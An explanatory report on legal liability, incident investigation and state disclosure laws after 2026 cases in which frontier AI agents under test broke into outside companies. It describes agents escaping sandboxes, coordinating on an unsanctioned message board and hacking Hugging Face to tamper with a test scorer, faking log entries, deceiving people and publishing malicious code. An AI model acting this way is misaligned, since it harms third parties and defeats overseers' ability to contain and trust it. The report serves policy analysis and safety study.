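# Liability and disclosure when a frontier AI system causes harm in testing or deployment

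## What happened in 2026 and who was involved

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, usually with money. Disclosure is a duty to tell regulators, the people harmed, investors or the public about an event. Both became pressing for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) in 2026, when several companies found that models under test had broken into other people's computer systems without being told to. The models were working as agents, taking actions on computers over many steps with little human direction.

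The largest case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The AI agents involved ran on models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have no known solution. One model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have had no contact with outside systems.

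OpenAI had deliberately left off the protections that its customers' versions carry. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement on the incident that it measures a model's full ability by running the test without production classifiers, the filters that stop a released model from pursuing dangerous hacking. This is sensible enough, because a filter that blocks hacking also hides how well the model can hack. The agents also ran without a released model's standing instructions and without the automatic review of its actions. No one monitored their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

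OpenAI later assessed how much these protections would have helped. It found that the production ChatGPT set-up could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The monitoring it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both figures are OpenAI's own retrospective estimates. They reflect well on the released product but poorly on the test, because OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way but had not extended the monitoring to these evaluations.

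The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI ran inside the test environment.

The number of agents comes from an outside source, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour and left out most other questions. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings under the same title, reported that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent was a separate run in its own sandbox, not a different AI system. The research prototype accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

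The agents were trying to get a better score. In their written reasoning, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Many already had a flag, which they had obtained by cheating, but they had read the published description of the test and wrongly concluded that a flag alone would not count. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the break-in gained them nothing. OpenAI's first statement, in July, gave a simpler account in which the models went to Hugging Face to take test solutions from its database. Some did look for solutions, but the fuller account came only in August. Reports that a law requires within days of an incident may be similarly incomplete.

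The length of the incident depends on which activity is counted. The agents were on the internet by 8 July. They first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July, and the intrusion there ended on 13 July. Activity inside OpenAI's network continued until 19 July.

OpenAI's technical report describes the damage at Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and staff messaging platform, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied users' private data and reposted some of it in public parts of the site. One agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account. The agents went from one server to administrator-level control across several server clusters in under 13 hours.

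Most of the harm was the exposure of confidential information rather than destruction. An agent altered one private code repository, but nobody merged or released the change. Those affected also had to shut out the intruders, replace stolen credentials and work out what the intruders had accessed or altered.

The agents also entered four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, by OpenAI's count, using credentials they found exposed on the internet. In two of those accounts, they only read data. They used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack. The test also harmed OpenAI's own systems, where the agents knocked out an internal service on 4 July and gained full administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

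Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using its own AI models, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible (Michigan Public, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, 2026). The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's investigators traced the attack to OpenAI itself only after an alarm in its network on 19 July.

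### The other cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found break-ins at three organisations. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

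All four happened in security tests built by the same outside firm, Irregular. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, which Anthropic attributed to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". As at OpenAI, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released models have. Each run involved a single agent working for between 10 and 34 hours.

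The harm varied a good deal:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target of the exercise. Across four runs it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It had recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to enter the company's database.
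- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, though when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points the model mostly kept going.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the January case, broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

When Anthropic first made contact in July, neither of the two organisations that it managed to reach had noticed anything.

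A separate case occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its normal practice, and that in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that the model used fake identities to deceive people and to try to plant malicious code.

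Some of the episodes involved no break-in. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one page was a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders, and that the model filled in the form as though it might have information to give. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists other incidents in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic flaw or reached data behind a paywall. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States.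 Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The Philadelphia police took the incident more seriously, saying in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that their cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

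| Developer and case | Setting | Harm | Who noticed first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Test | Code run on 41 servers; theft of credentials, private data and four code repositories | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: its own research systems, May to July | Training and test | Service outage; administrator access to a research cluster | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 (early version), January | Test built by Irregular | Break-in at third parties | Anthropic, in August |
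| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | Test built by Irregular | Theft of credentials and user data; deletion of records | Anthropic, in July |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 and PyPI | Test built by Irregular | Malicious code on 15 systems; break-in at a security company | PyPI's security systems removed the package; Anthropic found the break-in |
| Anthropic: internal research model | Test built by Irregular | Break-in at one company | Anthropic, in July |
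| Anthropic: Mythos 5 at AISI | Test by a government body | Deception of real people; attempt to plant malicious code | AISI |
| Anthropic: Haiku 4.5, Philadelphia, July | Test or internal use | False tip in a murder case | Anthropic |
| Meta | Test | Break-in at one company | — |
| Google | Test | Break-ins at three companies | — |

The table is surely incomplete. METR had already documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and the developers have mostly searched security tests so far.

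### Tests, internal use and released products

The middle column matters because the law often treats these settings differently. In a test, someone measures what a model can do or how it behaves, and testers often remove the model's protections when measuring dangerous abilities. Internal use is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. Training runs are similar to internal use, and several of the early warning signs at OpenAI came from training, when nobody was running a security test. Deployment means releasing the model to customers, normally with its protections on.

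Whether a case counts as testing or deployment depends on how the model was being used at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a commercial product and a test subject. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be a product, so a rule that applied only to released models would not have covered it.

None of the cases in the table began with a customer's request, which is somewhat reassuring about released products. Anthropic has a little evidence to support this. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main break-ins, and the checks built into its coding product would have blocked two of them. The Philadelphia tip is less reassuring because it required no hacking skill, only a vague assignment and a web form, and customers' agents often encounter web forms.

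Testing and deployment also differ in who gets hurt. A customer has accepted the developer's terms by contract, but the security company that installed Claude's package had not agreed to any terms and could not have known about the test.

### Who might be responsible

The obvious party to hold liable is the developer, the company that trains the model. In the Hugging Face incident there is hardly any other candidate, because OpenAI trained the models, chose the test, ran it, removed the protections and operated the sandbox.

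In other cases, a separate evaluator tested the model. Irregular built the tests in Anthropic's four break-ins, and each company was evidently mistaken about the internet connection. In the British case, the evaluator was a public body that had chosen to leave the connection on, and the model came from Anthropic. How much blame falls on each party depends partly on what one thinks went wrong, because Anthropic and Irregular could share the fault for an open connection, but Anthropic alone would be at fault for a reckless model. Anthropic has changed its mind about what went wrong. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's disposition to act as its developers intend. By September, after closer study, it had found that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real.

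OpenAI had installed a JFrog package manager in its test environment, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI was relying on the product to contain the agents, but JFrog may never have intended it for that purpose. This makes it hard to decide whether JFrog should be held responsible for flaws that nobody knew about.

A host is a company whose machines or platform the agent passes through. Modal and PyPI were hosts, though Modal says its platform was not compromised. Hugging Face was both a host and a victim, since the agents used its public pages to store stolen data and pass on instructions.

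Released products involve two more parties. A deployer is a business that uses a model in its own product or work, and a user is the person who gives the model instructions. In a hypothetical case, a property manager (the deployer) sets up a released model as a bookkeeping agent. A clerk (the user) tells it to get an overdue refund out of a supplier today, whatever it takes, and the agent logs in to the supplier's accounts with a password it found online. The supplier could plausibly complain about the deployer, the user, or the developer that trained an agent that would do this.

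The victims may also have contributed to the harm. OpenAI's agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed in public, and Anthropic's got into systems that had weak passwords or none at all. Poor security does not excuse an intrusion, but it can affect how much of their loss the victims recover.

### Who pays, and who must be told

Liability and disclosure are separate questions. A claim for payment needs a loss, someone who suffered it, and a legal ground for making someone else bear it. A duty to disclose usually applies without any of these if a statute or contract covers that type of event, and the time limit can run while lawyers are still arguing about fault.

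An event can matter a great deal for disclosure and hardly at all for liability. The Philadelphia tip probably cost the police very little, yet they plainly had an interest in knowing that it was false. The altered code repository at Hugging Face was a near miss, an event that did little or no harm but could have done much more. If someone had merged the change, it might have reached the software that runs the whole platform. Nobody can sue over an unmerged change, but a regulator that wanted to prevent the next break-in would still want to hear about it.

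In practice, liability can depend on disclosure. Most of the organisations that Claude broke into could not have made a claim in July, because they did not know they had grounds for one and needed Anthropic to tell them. But a developer that publishes a frank account of its failures also gives the people it harmed much of the evidence for their case. OpenAI's technical report, with its dated list of early signs, is as useful to a plaintiff as it is to anyone trying to build a safer sandbox. Severe penalties for harm can therefore undermine rules that rely on developers to report it.

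### In what sense the incidents were unpredictable

OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face "an unprecedented cyber incident", which seems a fair description of the particular act. It would have been hard to predict that agents in separate sandboxes would build a message board, recruit one another and attack a company unconnected to their task, to satisfy a check that the scorer did not make. Anthropic was also unprepared. Its testing before release had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted bounds.

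A person can foresee the kind of act without foreseeing its details, just as a dog's owner can know that it bites without knowing whom it will bite or when.

OpenAI knew that its models cheat on tasks, a habit AI researchers call reward hacking, which OpenAI traces back a decade. It also had more specific warning signs. On 8 May an agent in training tried to get past its restrictions after its task turned out to be impossible. On 13 May another used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run with similar behaviour, but the on-call staff advised that it need not be stopped. After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI closed the routes it had identified and restarted its security tests on 7 July, but the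 agents escaped again the next day. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the message board, and concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

There is less evidence from Anthropic, but it supports the same conclusion. In its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that the model could take "concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success", and that its skill at hacking made it better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic issued that report in April, three months before it discovered the first break-ins. In September it described the break-ins as more severe cases of failings it had already seen.

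How much this counts against a developer depends on how broadly the kind of harm is defined. If the definition is as broad as "an AI model does something harmful", no incident is a surprise. OpenAI could fairly say that most of the cheating it had seen was trivial, such as looking up answers on a public website, and very different from taking over another company's servers. That argument is weaker because by May its agents had already used strangers' credentials on the platform they later broke into. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

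The danger in Anthropic's four break-ins was easier to foresee. The models had instructions to attack whatever stood between them and the flag, which would obviously make them dangerous on the open internet. An engineer could have checked beforehand whether the connection was really closed.

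## Finding out what the system did and why

A developer that suspects its agents have broken into someone else's systems has to stop them, save the evidence, find out where they went and work out why they did it. OpenAI did these things in roughly that order in July and had trouble with most of them.

### The first tasks

OpenAI took ten days after the alert on 19 July to stop running all the models involved. Early on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, responders ended six computing jobs that the models had created, disabled 311 software repositories that agents were using to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had set up. They then blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the workloads it knew of that used that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped training the main one. It found one more version still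 running on 29 July.

Ending the runs is not enough if the agents have left things behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had stored in a cache, and used them to regain administrator access.

Cleaning up can also destroy evidence. Wiping a compromised machine and reinstalling its software, as OpenAI did, is the quickest fix, but it erases any data that nobody has copied. OpenAI did preserve the storage of its compromised package server on 5 July, and later saved the agents' files from an outside service before removing them. The model is also evidence, because investigators may want to rerun it from the middle of the incident. OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it so tightly that, by its own account, even its own researchers could not use it.

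An unusual problem with AI agents is that they may have edited the logs. Greenblatt and the two METR investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained the kind of access that would have let them alter it. A developer should therefore keep its main log on a system the agents cannot reach.

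Logs also expire. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August, but it still had the transcripts because the run was one of its own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same thing undetected, the log might have been gone by March. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when an investigation needs them, and setting a longer one from the start for agents that do risky work, such as handling money.

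OpenAI traced its agents to Hugging Face by comparing findings with the company. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in at the company, and that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server.

A search that starts from one known victim can easily miss others. OpenAI's list of outside services covered those its agents had entered during the Hugging Face attack. Reuters later tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Anthropic's wider search was better designed to find other victims. Its software scanned the transcripts for internet addresses and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. But Anthropic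 had already found the January case, which its first internal search had missed, while gathering transcripts to show METR for an outside investigation.

### Why the cause matters

The cause of the harm largely determines who is responsible. If someone misconfigured the sandbox, the blame falls on whoever set it up or should have checked it. If the model ignored a restriction, the developer that trained it bears more responsibility. If a user told the agent to break in, the user is the obvious defendant, perhaps along with a deployer or developer that made this easy.

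Ezell and colleagues divide causes into three kinds, drawing on methods that aviation investigators use for human error:

- **System factors** are choices in training and design that stay the same wherever the agent works, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** are the particular task, tools and information the agent had.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out a plan. They come last in the chain and usually have causes of the other two kinds. The term does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

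The Hugging Face attack had all three. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test gave agents many tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The agents also chose badly, often after recognising in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing it.

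OpenAI at least told the agents to use only one specified weakness. In Anthropic's four break-ins, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, which looks like a failing by whoever wrote them. To test how much a clearer instruction would have helped, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions, with a reminder of the scope inserted. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The original run had almost 1,900 actions, so a single warning at the start might not have helped much. Both the prompt and the model seem to have been at fault.

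Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault, and reruns like these can help estimate how likely that is. The estimates are rough because Anthropic started the reruns partway through the episode and another model simulated the responses from the outside world.

The same model can also cause harm for different reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the misconfigured connection in its own tests with the UK AI Security Institute's deliberate decision to give Mythos 5 internet access. An unintended connection suggests that someone failed to check it, while a deliberate one raises the question of whether giving this model access was a reasonable risk.

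### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues separate what should go in an incident report from what a developer or deployer should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including written reasoning, with times and identifiers |
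| The AI system | Exact model and version; settings needed to rerun it; links to public documentation | Training methods and data; a log of changes between versions; in severe cases, access to the model itself |
| Tools | What each tool is, its version, what it lets the agent do and whether it needs a login | What the agent did or tried to do with it, how it got access, and any errors |

Much of this evidence is missing from public accounts. In 2025 researchers showed that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories do not explain why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These are different defects, and nobody outside Microsoft can tell which one occurred without the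 logs.

Written reasoning is the most revealing part of the log, but it is not always reliable. In July Anthropic accepted Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. It later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only about 1% of the time. Anthropic has since conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. One of its new automatic monitors made the same mistake when Anthropic tried it on the transcript.

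### What outsiders still did not know in July

Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed the open questions about the Hugging Face case. The first four came from the researcher Stephen Casper.

How worrying was the event?

- What was the sandbox like, how hard was it to escape, and had OpenAI secured it adequately?
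- What prompts and incentives did the agents have, and did strong pressure produce the behaviour?
- How did the models' safeguards and abilities to act differ from those of released models? Were they "helpful-only", meaning trained to comply with any request?
- How much time and effort did it take to stop the harm or regain control?

How good were OpenAI's safety practices?

- How did it detect the breach, and how long did that take?
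- How did it contain the breach, how quickly, and did its own monitoring identify the problem?
- Had it seen similar incidents that should have warned it?
- How soon did it alert the parties affected?
- Was the test environment adequately secured?

What about the future?

- How and when would OpenAI resume testing or internal use of the models, and with what safeguards?
- Was any of the harm continuing?
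- What remained uncertain about the models' capabilities and risks, and about the new security measures?

By the end of August, most of these questions had at least a partial answer. The METR and Redwood investigators described the prompts and reported that neither model was helpful-only. OpenAI supplied almost all the information about detection, containment and earlier warnings. It set conditions for restarting work but gave no general date. The adequacy of its security is a matter of judgement, and the outside investigators had agreed not to assess it.

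### Who investigated

Hugging Face, the victim, could reconstruct what happened on its own servers but had to guess at the agents' purpose, because their reasoning was in OpenAI's files. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical postmortem, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood team access to that reasoning. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models. OpenAI limited their examination to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the irregular activity it had noticed in May and the later takeover of its own research systems. OpenAI said it chose those dates because agents first gained administrator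 access to the package server on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July.

The agreement limited the team to seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, and the agents' actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added a seventh, on whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. Greenblatt's list of exclusions included the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. The team also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a broader pattern. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes reconstructing a single event from comparing many events to find recurring causes, and the agreement allowed only the first.

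The investigators also could not query the research model behind about 95% of the activity, so they could not rerun it as Anthropic reran Mythos 5. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

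OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the team said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The team acknowledged that it made some drafting decisions partly because it was wary of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators. The report is good evidence of what the agents did and how they reasoned, but it offers little evidence of whether OpenAI was careless. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but hardly addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

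Anthropic had much better access when it investigated its own cases. Its staff could question the model partway through a transcript, change the evidence it was given, examine its internal activity and search its training data, so they could test explanations that the METR and Redwood team could only infer from transcripts. Anthropic still found no single root cause in training, and it too relied on AI models to grade many of the results.

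An obvious objection to the assessment is that Anthropic chose the questions and judged the answers. In Anthropic's favour, its conclusions became less flattering to the company between July and September, and it published the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to check. But it concentrated on the model and did not examine who should have noticed the open connection, and a negligence claim would depend heavily on that.

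Anthropic has since signed a broader agreement with METR. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

### Litigation holds and legal privilege

Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, US law requires it to keep relevant evidence. Its lawyers normally issue a litigation hold, an instruction to suspend deletion. If the company loses electronic evidence it should have kept, a federal court can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. If the company destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company.

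OpenAI almost certainly expected a claim after 20 July, when it connected its agents to Hugging Face. A legal hold from that date would cover staff messages and drafts as well as the agents' logs, and engineers would need to copy machines before wiping them.

Legal privilege affects what people write, and therefore what a hold can preserve. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an agent's transcript does not become secret because a lawyer has read it, but an expert's analysis of who was at fault might be protected. OpenAI described CrowdStrike, a security firm, as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", an arrangement commonly used to seek this protection.

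Involving lawyers in an investigation does not always keep its findings confidential. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, largely because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. Cautious lawyers may therefore ask engineers to write down times and events but to discuss fault only in conversations with counsel. An engineer's view that someone should have stopped the tests on 27 June would be valuable to anyone trying to prevent another break-in, but a defence lawyer would not want it in an email that the company might have to hand over.

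Privilege also discourages companies from being open with outside investigators, because sharing privileged material with them may forfeit the privilege. This could be one reason to keep a company's own response out of an inquiry like METR's, although OpenAI has not said so.

### The case for a standing investigator

The Decoder reported in July that METR wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. This would still depend on the companies' consent. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities need investigative powers, partly because, currently, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet.

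Air-accident boards offer a model. The US National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate within an accident and can compel evidence. Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff, but their lawyers cannot take part. The board looks for causes and does not decide liability. Litigants cannot use its reports in lawsuits for damages, though they can use much of the factual material its staff collect. An AI board with similar powers could have asked OpenAI about May and Anthropic about the connection, and compared the two companies using the same methods.

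Confidentiality is an obstacle to investigation, but probably a manageable one. OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained the research model, and a board would need those details to explain the model's behaviour. The board could examine them on the company's premises, as Ezell and colleagues suggest for sensitive systems, and leave them out of its public report. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood team access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts on similar terms.

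Slow investigations would be a bigger problem. Major air-accident investigations often take a year or more, and by September Anthropic was already testing two successors to the models involved in its incidents. A board would have to publish early findings and correct them later, as Anthropic did. It would also have to ignore most incidents because there are so many.

The hardest choice is whether the board's conclusions should be privileged, so that plaintiffs cannot use them in court. Engineers will speak more freely if they are, but victims must then pay to prove the cause themselves, against a company that holds nearly all the evidence. Giving victims the factual record but keeping the conclusions out of court seems a fair compromise. Even without a new board, a legislature could give an existing agency the power to set the scope of an outside inquiry and to order a developer to preserve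 evidence. That would have prevented OpenAI from choosing the 18 days.

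## Reporting an incident to US states

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California was the only state with a law in force that required developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models (SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, and California's emergency office decided that the break-in was not one.

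SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Mission Local, SB 1047 would have made developers determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut their models down. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and OpenAI also opposed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, left the audits and the shutdown mechanism out of SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

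### The four categories

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) without authorisation, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
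4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

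These definitions leave out some very serious events. If a foreign government copied a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53 unless someone was hurt as a result. Nor would the developer have to report an agent that, acting on its own, stole $900 million from bank accounts and accurately logged every step, because nobody was injured, the loss was under $1 billion and the agent did not deceive its developer. The developer would, however, have to report a loss of control that broke one person's arm.

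### Filing a report in California

Every frontier developer must report incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Reporting is voluntary for models trained with less computation, however capable they are.

Under SB 53, every company that trains a frontier model has a duty to report incidents, but only a "large" frontier developer can be fined for failing to do so. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

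A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

An SB 53 report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. OpenAI's first public account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face was incomplete. If that account had been an SB 53 report, the reporting rules would not have required OpenAI to update it. But SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

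Anyone can file a report through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. Cal OES and the state attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Even lawmakers may get redacted copies (CalMatters, 2025). Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027. It may contain very little if Cal OES reads the definition as narrowly as it did in August.

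The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that can be fined.

The same penalty applies to a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An event that nobody had to report could therefore still lead to a fine if the developer had not followed its framework.

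Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's four categories almost word for word. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law and the first to require an annual independent audit of a developer's compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the three laws use materially identical thresholds for computing power and revenue.

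| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Frontier developers, with no stated territorial limit | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at accredited colleges is exempt | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in Illinois |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours |
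| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
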